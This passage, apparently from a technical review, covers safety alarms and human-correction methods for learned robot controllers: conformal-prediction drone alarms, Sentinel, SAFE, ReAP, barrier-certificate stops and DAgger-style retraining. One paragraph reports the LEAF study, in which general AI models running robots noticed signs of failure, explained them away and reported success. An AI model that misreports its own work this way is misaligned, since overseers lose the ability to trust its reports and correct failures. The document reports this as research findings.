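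The guarantee does not require advance notice. An alarm satisfies it even by sounding at the state where the labeller would have pressed stop. If the labeller presses stop at the moment of impact, the alarm may sound as the drone hits the wall. Labellers therefore need to mark danger while there is still time to act.

The alarm can also give a graded reading, called a *p*-value, which is

(1 + the number of stored error states with αᵢ at least as large as the current score) / (*N* + 1).

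If 7 of 25 error states are at least as far from the other error states as the drone's current state is, the *p*-value is 8/26, or 0.31. The alarm sounds when the *p*-value is above ε. Feldman and colleagues described the *p*-value as the probability that a person would object in the first version of their paper, but left that out of the revised version. The *p*-value measures how typical the current state is of past errors. Turning it into a probability of danger would also require knowing how common unsafe flights are and how often safe flights pass through similar states.

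### Testing the alarm in simulation

In one simulated test, a quadcopter flew towards the centre of a room among four pillars its controller did not know about. The controller used model predictive control, which plans the next 20 steps with a model of the drone's motion, carries out the first and then plans again. This controller was not a neural network, but the alarm works the same way for any controller. A program ended each flight at the moment of collision, so no person labelled the flights.

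The original controller crashed in 52% of flights. Feldman and colleagues built an alarm from 25 crashes with ε = 0.2 and flew 50 new flights, ending each one if the alarm sounded. None crashed, though the first version of the paper reported crashes in 4% of flights, or two out of 50. The guarantee allows about five crashes on average, so both results are consistent with it. But the simulation ended flights instantly, whereas a real drone needs time and space to stop.

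Feldman and colleagues then repeated the procedure 20 times, with 25 new crashes and 500 test flights each time. The average rate of unwarned crashes stayed below ε × β at every setting. Using both safe and unsafe examples led to fewer false alarms than using only one kind. An alarm based only on safe examples did badly because many new flights started far from any recorded safe flight.

The same test compared the nearest-neighbour alarm with three types of classifier: a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. For a fair comparison, each classifier used 15 crashes for training and 10 to set its threshold. At a given miss rate, the alarm had fewer false alarms than all but one of them. The exception was a random forest that gave safe and unsafe examples equal total weight, which did about equally well. The alarm's main advantages are therefore that it can use every crash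 for both training and setting the threshold, and that it needs no tuning.

The gate-flying policy described earlier was a harder test, since the alarm had to work from camera images. One of the researchers watched replays of 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 of them. Each image had 50 by 50 pixels in three colours, or 7,500 numbers, which the alarm compressed to 400. Feldman and colleagues tried four ways to compress them:

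- Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which images vary most.
- Kernel PCA, a version that can also capture curved patterns.
- An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and restore them.
- CLIP, a network that other researchers had already trained on captioned pictures.

The first three learned only from safe flights, because the proof holds only if the error states do not influence the compression. In each of 20 repetitions, Feldman and colleagues built alarms from 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights and tested them on the other 15 unsafe and 55 safe flights. The average miss rate was below ε for all four methods. PCA and kernel PCA had the fewest false alarms, and the autoencoder had the most, probably because it had too little data. All four were fast enough to use in flight, taking an average of 0.4 to 24 milliseconds per image.

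The same person provided the labels for building and testing the alarm, so a low miss rate means the alarm agreed with that person in that room. The original policies also failed often, in 52% and 22.5% of flights. For a policy that fails once in a hundred flights, someone would have to watch about 2,500 flights to collect 25 stops.

A low failure rate also makes most alarms false. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of unsafe flights and sounds in 10% of safe ones. In 1,000 flights with a 52% failure rate, it sounds 464 times and is correct 416 times. With a 1% failure rate, it sounds 107 times and is correct only 8 times.

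### Falling back on recorded safe flights

Ending a flight whenever the alarm sounds prevents crashes but does not get the drone to its goal. Feldman and colleagues therefore added a fallback, which steers the drone towards recorded safe flights that stay outside the suspect region. The original controller flies the drone as long as all 20 steps of its plan are outside the region. If any planned state is inside, the fallback finds the state in those safe flights closest to the drone's current state and follows that flight from there, avoiding the region on the way. The original controller resumes once the drone is near the recorded path and the predicted moment of danger has passed, or after a time limit.

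They compared this fallback with three alternatives, using 25 crashes and ε = 0.1. The original controller crashed in 52% of flights.

| Change to the controller | Collisions in 50 flights |
|---|---|
| Falls back on recorded safe flights | 7 (14%) |
| Must avoid the suspect region at nearly any cost | 16 (32%) |
| Pays a smaller penalty for entering the region | 15 (30%) |
| Switches to the action with the lowest predicted risk | 25 (50%) |

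Forbidding the suspect region works worse because the region only covers places where the original controller tended to crash. If that controller always flew straight at a pillar and hit the front, the region would surround the front of the pillar. A planner that has to avoid the region but still takes the shortest route will fly close around its edge, and may clip a corner of the pillar where no flight had crashed before. Every remaining collision then happens outside the region, so the region covers none of the new controller's errors instead of 90%. In the simulations, collisions did move to the corners.

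With the fallback, the original controller still flies the drone until the alarm sounds. Up to that point the flights are like those in the labelled data, so the alarm's guarantee still holds. After the fallback returns control, the guarantee no longer strictly holds, because the drone may be somewhere the original controller would not have taken it.

The predicted-risk method uses a neural network to estimate the danger of each action. Its estimates stayed low even though the drone crashed almost as often as before, perhaps because the drone chose actions unlike any in the data. The comparison does not show this method at its best, because Feldman and colleagues trained it on 25 unsafe states and gave it no practice, whereas its developers used several hundred and then improved it through further practice.

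If the fallback always succeeded after an alarm, the only remaining collisions would be those without a warning, which would occur in at most ε × β of flights. Here that is 0.1 × 0.52, or 5.2%. Feldman and colleagues call this a heuristic because no theorem shows that the fallback will succeed. In a larger comparison, with 20 data sets and 500 flights for each of ten values of ε, the collision rate was roughly ε × β. The alternatives improved little or not at all as ε fell.

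The 14% in the table is almost three times the heuristic rate of 5.2%. If 5.2% were the true rate, seven or more collisions in 50 flights would happen only about 1.4% of the time, so bad luck in those flights is unlikely to explain the difference. That set of 25 crashes may have produced a worse alarm than average, or the fallback may have failed after some alarms. In the first version of the paper, the collision rate in the same test was 6% with the fallback and 36% with the region forbidden. The fallback did better both times, but the size of its benefit is uncertain.

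### Thirty flights with a real drone

For the physical test, Feldman and colleagues used the 100 labelled flights described earlier, 52 of which were unsafe. The labeller had objected to flights that passed too near a gate, as well as to the problems with the table and the ladder. The controller already had some ability to avoid obstacles. Without that ability, the simulated drone nearly always crashed, which left no safe flights to fall back on. The method therefore needs an original controller that is safe reasonably often.

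They chose ε = 0.096 for a heuristic error rate of 5%. The resulting suspect region covered the table, lamp, ladder and gate, and extended in front of them because the labeller pressed stop before the drone reached them.

The real drone flew from two starting points to three goals, five times each. A person flew it to the starting point, the modified controller took over for 25 seconds, and the person then landed it. The drone's position came from a motion-capture system, which most homes and workplaces would not have.

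The drone flew higher over the table, did not get stuck near the gate and went around the ladder. Its danger reading occasionally rose above ε, which never happened with the modified controller in simulation. On one flight it spiked as the drone headed for the middle of the ladder. The drone then moved right and avoided going underneath. Feldman and colleagues suggest that small differences between the simulated and real drone caused these readings.

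These flights show that labels from simulation can change a real drone's behaviour in the intended way. How many accidents the method prevented is unknown, because the original controller flew these routes only in simulation. On at least one of the six routes, the original controller was already safe enough that the alarm never sounded in simulation, so flights there provide little evidence about the fallback.

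### Warning a quarter of a second earlier

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) changed the method so that the guarantee covers advance warning. Test pilots fly aircraft whose behaviour is still uncertain, and they need to know when to abandon a manoeuvre. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot pushed the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A flight became unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 *g*, half the acceleration due to gravity.

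The researchers collected 50 unsafe flights with randomly varied aircraft properties. From each, they stored the measurements taken 0.25 seconds before the aircraft broke the limit, rather than at the moment it did. Conformal prediction then limits how often the alarm fails to sound at least 0.25 seconds before the limit is broken. In tests with ten data sets and 500 flights, the average miss rate stayed below the target.

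The alarm uses the latest three sets of measurements to predict the aircraft's condition 0.25 seconds ahead, then compares the prediction with the stored examples. This caused fewer false alarms than comparing the measurements directly. PCA, one of the best methods for the gate images, did poorly here because it preserves what varies most in the data rather than what helps to predict the future. Only one method did better than predicting the aircraft's condition, and it used the known 0.5 *g* limit, which would not exist if safety depended on a pilot's judgement.

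A quarter of a second is barely enough for a person to react to a simple signal, let alone to recover an aircraft. Storing measurements from further back would give more notice but make safe and unsafe flights harder to tell apart. The study also took its labels from a formula, so it does not test whether the method works with real pilots' judgement.

No independent team appears to have repeated the drone experiments, although the code is public. *Learning to Probe LLM-Guided Controllers for Hallucinations via Conformally Regularized Prompt Sampling* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, 2026) cites the method but studies a different problem, predicting how well a robot will perform when a language model chooses its controller's settings.

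## Other alarms, and what happens after one sounds

Feldman and colleagues' alarm learns from the moments when a person pressed stop. Many other robot alarms learn from labels that are easier to collect, such as whether each run completed its task. The choice of label affects what an alarm can detect. Whether an alarm prevents harm depends on what the robot does next and how much time is left.

### Strangeness, failure and danger

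An alarm can detect an unfamiliar situation, an impending task failure, or impending danger. Each can occur without the others, as in Luo and colleagues' task of moving a coffee can with a bottle resting on it. A new tablecloth makes the camera images unfamiliar, but the arm may still do the job safely. If the gripper misses the can, the task fails harmlessly. If the bottle falls in an otherwise familiar scene, the task still succeeds, and only an alarm for danger would sound.

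Alarms that detect unfamiliar observations can sound constantly in a new setting. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested several alarms on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. When the boxes were of unfamiliar sizes, three alarms that compared the robots' observations with those from past successes sounded in every run, including the 41% in which the policy succeeded. With familiar boxes, the same three alarms stayed silent in 95% to 98% of successful runs.

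### Sentinel

Agia's own alarm, Sentinel, checks for signs that the task is failing. Suppose a policy plans 16 actions, carries out 8 and then plans another 16. The last 8 actions of the old plan and the first 8 of the new one cover the same moments. A policy that is working well usually plans similar motions for those moments both times, whereas a failing one may plan to go left the first time and right the second.

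Sentinel samples many plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the old set and the new one. Comparing just one plan from each set could mislead, because a policy may have two good routes and pick between them at random. Sentinel adds up the distances over the run so far, so repeated small disagreements count as well as large ones. The alarm sounds when the sum passes a threshold that only 5% of past successful runs exceeded.

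This comparison misses failures in which the policy is consistently wrong, such as when it stalls or confidently puts an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also uses a general vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress, based on the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. When the model (GPT-4o) received a single image instead of a video, it classified every successful run as failing. In simulation, comparing plans caught 44% of the consistent failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, with a 7% increase in the false alarm rate.

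Agia also tested Sentinel on a physical robot that pushes a chair, in ten failed and ten successful runs. Comparing plans caught eight failures, the vision-language model caught nine, and together they caught all ten and raised one false alarm.

Sentinel needs only a task description and some successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for the chair. Its guarantee limits false alarms from the plan comparison in conditions like those of the successful runs. It does not limit missed failures, because doing so would also require failed runs. By the rank argument from the previous section, ten runs cannot support a false-alarm limit below 1/11, or 9.1%, so they are too few for the 5% target.

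### SAFE and SAFECAST

*SAFE* (2025) reports that when a VLA model starts to fail, the numbers in its last internal layer tend to move into the same region whatever the task. In one run, they entered that region when the robot dropped a pot. The SAFE alarm is a small neural network that takes in these numbers at each step and outputs a failure score. People label each training run only as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from successful runs, so here too the guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures.

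The researchers trained SAFE on some simulated tasks and tested it on others. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, averaged over several VLA models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Alarm | Familiar tasks (%) | Unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simplest version | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| Distance to the nearest past examples | 81.3 | 73.9 |
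| Strangeness, measured by LogpZO | 79.7 | 71.0 |
| Strangeness, measured by RND | 74.6 | 66.0 |
| Sentinel's comparison of plans | 63.5 | 65.1 |

The alarms in the first two rows did equally well on familiar tasks, and SAFE did better only on unseen ones. Sentinel's figures exclude OpenVLA, which plans one action at a time, so it has no overlapping plans to compare. With one of the other models, π₀-FAST, comparing plans beat this version of SAFE on unseen tasks by about five points.

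SAFE works only if its user can read the policy's internal signals. Its threshold also came from familiar tasks, so the limit on false alarms may not hold on unseen tasks. To address this mismatch, *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds distracting objects to scenes, rewords the instructions, runs the policy again and labels the new runs. It then trains the same type of alarm and sets its threshold using both the old and the new runs.

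SAFECAST was tested in altered simulated scenes and on a physical arm with new objects, new tasks and changed lighting. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | Alarm that always sounds | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π₀ | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
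| Physical arm, π₀ | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Physical arm, π₀-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST scored higher than SAFE in every test, but with π₀ on the physical arm, an alarm that always sounds scored higher than both. F1 doesn't count correct silence during successful runs, so a constant alarm scores well when failures are common. Its score of 0.73 means that about 58% of those runs failed. The scores are also averages over nine thresholds, including some at which an alarm rarely sounds. Even so, the result suggests that SAFE and SAFECAST missed many of π₀'s failures.

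Some of the extra runs can be simulated. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that an alarm trained in simulation, with a threshold set on physical runs, did better than one trained only on physical runs.

### ReAP

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result of the robot's next actions, which Sentinel and SAFE do not. Its detector compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers, *z*, and converts *z* into a risk score between 0 and 1. In training, the target score is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one. A second network takes *z* and the actions the policy has just proposed, and estimates what *z* will be after the robot carries them out. The detector then scores this estimate. The alarm sounds if either the current score or the predicted one crosses its threshold.

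Liu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left undisturbed. Random guessing would score 50%. With OpenVLA, the predictor scored 76%. Its score fell to 67% when it received actions from a different run of the same task, so it does use the proposed actions.

Having two ways to trigger the alarm catches more failures but causes more false alarms. In one test with OpenVLA, each threshold had a false alarm target of 15%. The detector caught 45 of 75 failures, the predictor caught 58, and the combined alarm caught 62. In the 75 successful runs, the detector sounded in 14, the predictor in 13, and the combined alarm in 21 (28%). With π₀, the combined alarm caught 51 of 60 failures and sounded in only 3 of 90 successful runs.

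On three unseen tasks, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 65.3% for SAFE. This 2.4-point difference is much smaller than the 7-point variation between ReAP's training runs. The thresholds came from runs of the unseen tasks, so a user would still need to collect some successful runs of each new task.

ReAP's best thresholds also depend on what fraction of the run is complete, which a working robot can only estimate. When Liu and colleagues used elapsed time instead, the detector's balanced accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with OpenVLA and from 84% to 83% with π₀.

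ReAP often gave some warning before a failure began. Another AI model estimated when each failure started. For the failures ReAP caught, its alarms came before the estimated start by an average of 8% of the run with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π₀, or about 43 and 24 steps in a 535-step run. SAFE's alarms came slightly after the estimated start.

On a physical two-armed robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. The cube alarm needed only 83 labelled runs, close to the 100 labelled flights for Feldman and colleagues' drone. But the researchers only recorded the alarms and let the robot continue, so the test does not show whether responding to them would have prevented any failures.

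SAFE and ReAP would both miss the falling bottle if similar runs in their training data were labeled "success". Although neither study tried it, people could instead label each run as safe or unsafe, which would still take only one label per run.

### Latent safety filters

A latent safety filter learns about danger directly and also chooses how the robot responds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced the method for failures that are easy to see but hard to define, such as spilling the contents of a bag. Training the filter requires recordings of both safe and unsafe behaviour, with labels marking which images show a failure.

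A world model compresses each image into a list of numbers *z* and predicts how *z* will change after each possible action. A classifier learns a margin ℓ(*z*) from the labels, positive for safe images and negative for failures. The filter then computes a value *V*, which in its simplest form satisfies

*V*(*z*) = the smaller of ℓ(*z*) and [the largest *V*(next *z*) that any action can achieve].

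*V* is negative if the robot has already failed or can no longer avoid failing. Suppose a level bag has a margin of 2, a tilted bag 1 and a spilled bag −1. If the bag is tilting slowly, the arm can level it again, so *V* is 1. If it is tilting so fast that every action ends in a spill, *V* is −1, even though nothing has fallen out yet. When the policy proposes an action that would make *V* too low, the filter replaces it with the action that keeps *V* highest, so nobody has to demonstrate a recovery.

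This calculation can be wrong because the classifier and world model are both learned and imperfect. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can "hallucinate" where it lacks data. If no recording shows a robot entering a hazardous area, the model may predict that entering it is harmless, and the filter will then allow it.

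*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new hazard while the robot is in use by giving the filter a picture of it. During training, any image from the world model's data can serve as the hazard, so the filter learns to avoid whatever it is shown. This feedback is very sparse, but the method relies on a world model already trained on many recordings.

### A protective stop in 180 faulty runs

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, connected an alarm to a simulated arm's brakes and measured the effect. Their alarm checks a barrier certificate, a function *B* that assigns a non-negative number to every state. *B* is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance that the robot ever leaves the safe region is at most *B*(*x*₀), the value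 at the start. For example, if *B* starts at 0.05, it can reach 1 in at most 5% of runs, since otherwise its average would have risen.

A network that learns *B* from data may get the last condition wrong, especially if the robot later develops a fault. The alarm tests that condition with an imaginary bet. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets at each step that *B* will rise, which multiplies the stake by

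1 + λ × (change in *B*),

where λ is the size of the bet. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. Suppose that *B* rises by a fifth at every step and the alarm always makes the largest bet allowed, λ = 1/*B*. The stake then grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and passes 10 at the thirteenth step.

Cao and colleagues wanted earlier alarms for the arm, so they used a threshold that starts at about 3.7 and rises to 10 by the end of the run. In the same example, the alarm would sound at the eighth step. This threshold also raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%.

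They ran a VLA model on three tasks with six faults, such as commands that moved the arm in the wrong direction or a constant push on its hand. A run was unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. When the alarm sounded, the arm received a zero-motion command and its brakes locked. The researchers also used a few extra runs to estimate how the fault distorted the arm's motion, then corrected the commands to compensate. The last column of the table shows the results after this correction.

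| Result in 180 faulty runs | No stop | Stop at the alarm | Corrected commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the workspace | 83 (46.1%) | 19 (10.6%) | 1 (0.6%) |
| Completed the task | 12 (6.7%) | 10 (5.6%) | 101 (56.1%) |

The stop prevented most of the unsafe runs. It reduced the number of completed tasks by only two, mainly because the faulty arm rarely completed a task even without the stop. All 12 completions without the stop came in runs with a 10-newton push, which never moved the arm out of the workspace. The alarm still sounded in half of those runs. Across all the faults, it sounded in 137 runs, and in at least 54 of them the arm would have stayed inside the workspace without the stop. It did not sound in any of 30 runs without a fault.

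With a 25-newton push or strongly misdirected commands, the arm sometimes left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds, before enough evidence had built up to trigger the alarm. When the alarm sounded first, it typically did so 2.6 seconds before the arm would have left the workspace. With a constant threshold of 10, the alarm sounded later, and 22% of runs were unsafe despite the stop. The alarm also used 134 exact measurements from the simulator, many of which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors.

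### When stopping is dangerous

A robot arm bolted to a table can safely lock its brakes, unless it is pinching someone's hand. A drone falls if its rotors stop, so the equivalent of stopping is hovering, which takes continuous control. A driverless car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind.

A walking robot may fall over if it freezes in mid-step. A rough model is a pole half a metre tall with all its weight at the top. If it starts at rest, leaning by 2 degrees, its lean reaches 20 degrees in only about 0.7 seconds. The fallback therefore has to keep the robot balanced until its feet are in a stable position, and only then can the motors switch off.

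Any fallback must fit within a time budget:

delay before the response + time to reach a safe state < time left before harm.

Suppose a drone is flying at 2 metres per second towards a ladder 2 metres away and can slow down by 4 metres per second each second. Once it starts braking, it stops in half a second and travels half a metre. The rest of the stopping distance depends on the delay before braking starts.

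| What causes the delay | Delay (seconds) | Total stopping distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic response | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Waiting for a chunk of actions to finish | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A person noticing and pressing stop | 1 | 2.5 |
| A reply from GPT-4o in Agia's tests | 14 | 28.5 |

The drone stops in time only in the first two cases. Doubling its speed would double the distance covered during the delay and quadruple the braking distance. Agia uses the slow vision-language model only for failures that do not need an urgent response, and uses the faster comparison of plans to detect erratic behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that this comparison takes about 0.22 seconds, including sampling the plans, and that ReAP's detector takes 0.01 seconds.

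A fallback can also fail because of the same fault that set off the alarm. If a drone's position estimate is wrong, a hover that relies on the same estimate may drift into a wall. Returning to a recorded safe path, as in Feldman and colleagues' method, has the same weakness. A separate sensor would help, and so would an alarm that sounds early enough for the drone to land.

### Calling a person or acting alone

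A person can often deal with a situation that no engineer planned for, but each call for help takes up their time. ReAP sounded an alarm in 28% of successful runs with OpenVLA and about 3% with π₀. An arm that completes 200 tasks a day would make about 56 unnecessary calls with OpenVLA and 7 with π₀. If the robot instead responds to the alarm automatically, it doesn't interrupt anyone, but each false alarm changes how it moves, which can itself be dangerous.

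People's past decisions to take over can help set the threshold at which a robot calls for help. Wan and colleagues describe how HG-DAgger, the human-gated method mentioned earlier, measures the policy's uncertainty in states where a driver took over. The trained policy can then flag similar states on its own. Sirius-Fleet relaxes its thresholds as the policies improve, so it calls people less often.

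A robot run by a general AI model could instead report its own problems, but these reports are unreliable. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models on 40 simulated tasks with hidden difficulties, such as a lock that turns in the unusual direction. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 50% of the tasks on its first attempt, and in 87% of those successes it corrected a mistake along the way. But when a failure was hard to see, the models often noticed something odd, explained it away and reported success.

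The two kinds of response can work in sequence. The robot first moves to a state where it can wait safely, then calls a person, who either decides whether it should continue or takes over and shows it what to do. The move to a safe state has to be fast, but the person can take longer. A hovering drone can wait only until its battery runs low, so it also needs a safe place to land if nobody answers.

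## Retraining on human corrections

An alarm does not change the policy, so a robot that gets into trouble beside a ladder will probably do so again. If a person takes over and steers it clear, the recording shows the right commands for a situation that the demonstrations did not cover. Training the policy on such recordings could prevent similar alarms.

### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

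Most methods for doing this descend from DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. Record an expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy and save the states that it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those states.
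4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2 several times, then keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

During step 2, the policy usually controls the robot, even when its commands are wrong. The expert's answers therefore cover the places the robot reaches because of the policy's mistakes.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game where the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A person supplied five steering commands per second. Ordinary imitation did not improve with more data, because the person's laps were similar and rarely showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell after fifteen. This feedback was far from sparse, since fifteen laps contain about 15,000 steering commands, or 50 minutes of driving.

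In a second game, the expert was a program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A policy that imitated it often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert was never in. DAgger recorded what the expert would do in that position, and the policy learned to get free.

### Why recovery matters

With ordinary imitation, the expected damage can grow as ε*T*², where *T* is the number of steps in a run and ε is the error rate in situations the demonstrator would have met. With DAgger, ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches. Let *u* be the maximum extra damage one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

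Now imagine a run in which the policy controls the first few steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the policy one more step adds at most *u* times the probability of a mistake at that step. It takes *T* such changes to get from a run controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the policy, so

extra damage ≤ *u* × ε × *T*.

If a run has 300 steps, ε is 0.001 and the expert can always get back on course within five steps, DAgger's bound is 5 × 0.001 × 300, or 1.5 bad steps. The bound that Ross and colleagues give for ordinary imitation is 0.001 × 300², or 90. (The earlier calculation gave 45 because it assumed a limit on the error rate at every step, whereas theirs assumes a limit only on the average over the run.) Doubling the length of the run doubles DAgger's bound but quadruples the one for ordinary imitation.

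This improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from the controller's mistakes. If a robot arm drops a glass and breaks it, the expert cannot undo the damage, and every later step may count as a failure. Then *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound grows with *T*² again. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible mistakes, which include many of the accidents people most want to prevent. DAgger can still make those mistakes rarer by lowering ε.

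The guarantee also covers only the best policy from a long series of rounds, and the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to *u* × *T*. It does not limit the damage that earlier policies do while people are collecting the data.

### From labels to takeovers

Step 3 is hard for a person. If a robot arm receives eight numbers fifteen times a second, the person would have to supply 120 correct numbers for every second of motion, without controlling the arm. Letting the robot continue after a mistake can also be expensive on a factory floor, though it is harmless in a game.

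Later methods therefore let the person take control. Wan and colleagues describe four of them:

- HG-DAgger (2019) lets a driver take over whenever a car gets into an unsafe state, and trains the policy on the driver's corrections.
- ThriftyDAgger (2021), described earlier, makes the robot ask for help.
- Sirius (2023) collects takeovers while robot arms are at work. Before retraining, it weights the corrections by how reliable the robot has been in each state.
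- HIL-SERL puts takeovers into the data for reinforcement learning, so the policy can go beyond copying the person. It reached near-perfect success on precise tasks within a few hours.

A takeover can prevent an accident as well as provide training data. But it provides the right action only for the states reached while the person was in control, whereas DAgger's proof requires the right action for every state that the policy reached. The *u* × ε × *T* bound therefore does not automatically apply to training on takeovers.

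### Adding rewards to corrections

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence argue that corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything. An operator who takes over disrupts the run, even skilled operators are inconsistent, and corrections do little to make a policy faster. The team's method, RECAP, also learns from runs that nobody corrected.

People label each run as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and treats a failed run as if a very large number remained. RECAP then scores an action by what happens over the next 50 steps:

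advantage = (predicted steps remaining before) − (predicted steps remaining after) − 50.

If the prediction falls from 400 to 320 over 50 steps, the robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress, so the advantage is 30. RECAP sets a threshold on the advantage so that roughly 40% of the new data counts as good. It trains the policy on all the data, with a text label marking each action as good or bad, and gives the policy the "good" label when the robot is in use. Human corrections are always labeled "good".

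One test was assembling cardboard boxes for a factory, with a ten-minute limit. Each of two rounds used 600 autonomous trials and 360 trials with human takeovers. The robot completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round, but about twice as many as it had originally after the second. The final policy succeeded about 90% of the time at both folding and labelling the box. On two other hard tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as before and failed roughly half as often.

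Corrections may not have caused most of this improvement. A policy for folding T-shirts and shorts became 50% more productive after two rounds of retraining without human takeovers. In another test without takeovers, two rounds of 600 runs taught a policy to stop leaving a shirt's collar face down, and it then succeeded 97% of the time. Hundreds of simple verdicts can apparently replace detailed corrections when the policy already succeeds fairly often.

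*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots for shops. It also marks every correction as good, which is reasonable only if people always make good corrections.

### Learning where people are consistent

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, avoid the assumption that every correction is equally good. They freeze a VLA model and train a small network to adjust the actions it proposes. A separate network, the correction model, predicts how a person would change each proposal and how much people's corrections vary. The training penalty is the average, over all the action's components, of

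((chosen action − predicted human correction) / predicted spread)².

In the phone-charging task, a person's corrections varied about three times as much in one of the arm's joints as in another. The same deviation from the person's choice therefore carries a penalty about nine times as large in the joint with more consistent corrections. Reinforcement learning has more freedom to improve on the person's choice in the other joint.

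Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other methods that keep the VLA model frozen. RLT, which shares several authors with RECAP, also learns from takeovers. DSRL learns only from trial and error. Every method had 90 practice runs per physical task and 45 for the simulated one. For BEE and RLT, about 20 of these were correction runs that people recorded in advance. Each success rate comes from 60 test runs.

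| Task | Original policy (%) | DSRL (%) | RLT (%) | BEE (%) | Steps under human control while training BEE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0 | 93.3 | 58.3 | 100.0 | 12.2 |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0 | 13.3 | 21.7 | 85.0 | 17.0 |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7 | 31.7 | 73.3 | 90.0 | 65.3 |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3 | 30.0 | 76.7 | 90.0 | 27.4 |
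| Average | 38.8 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 91.2 | 30.5 |

The phone and cloth scores cover only the final, precise part of the task. With about three times as much practice, RLT reached 96.7% on the phone charger, so BEE's advantage there was mainly that it learned faster. Zhao and colleagues wrote their own version of RLT because no public code existed. In the cloth task, a person controlled the robot for about two-thirds of BEE's online training, so the human feedback was not sparse.

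Plain DAgger did worse than no retraining. On the phone charger task, it lowered success from 90% to 63.3%, apparently because the policy copied corrections that were inconsistent with each other. HIL-SERL scored 0% on the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues tried it, and the operator was in control more than 90% of the time. But it had to learn those tasks without a pretrained policy, from at most 90 runs of about a minute each. Its earlier near-perfect results were on other tasks, after hours of practice.

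### Sketches instead of joysticks

Steering a robot arm by hand takes special equipment and training. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets people draw a path on the camera image, mark a target point or give a rough direction. A small model converts this hint into a rough motion, and the robot's policy refines it. The hint dominates the first chunk of actions, and the policy gradually regains control over the following chunks.

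After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users tried this on the task of putting bread in a toaster. They got about as far with the task as experienced users did, but needed to step in more often. Experienced users could anticipate failures, whereas beginners tended to respond after something had gone wrong.

Zou and colleagues then used the guided runs for two or three rounds of DAgger. Averaged over three tasks with the VLA model π₀.₅, the success rate rose by 15.5 percentage points and the number of hints per run fell from 2.86 to 1.60. On the toaster task, averaged over three policies, the success rate rose by 21.3 points and hints per run fell from 2.60 to 0.47.

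One task was pushing a ball across an uneven platform to a flag. The demonstrations covered five layouts, and the guided runs and the test both used a sixth. The result shows that a policy can adapt to a new layout with help, but it is unknown whether the policy would then work on a seventh.

### Corrections without retraining

Retraining on human corrections may not help a controller in situations where nobody corrected it. In *OopsieRecover*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) trained π₀.₅ on five to eight human takeovers per simulated task, as in HG-DAgger. The controller improved in the exact starting positions where people had corrected it, but not when the objects or the scene changed.

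Their own method leaves the policy frozen and turns each correction into a rule. The person takes over and also explains the problem, for example, "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model uses the recording and the explanation to write a formula of the form

cost = gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost).

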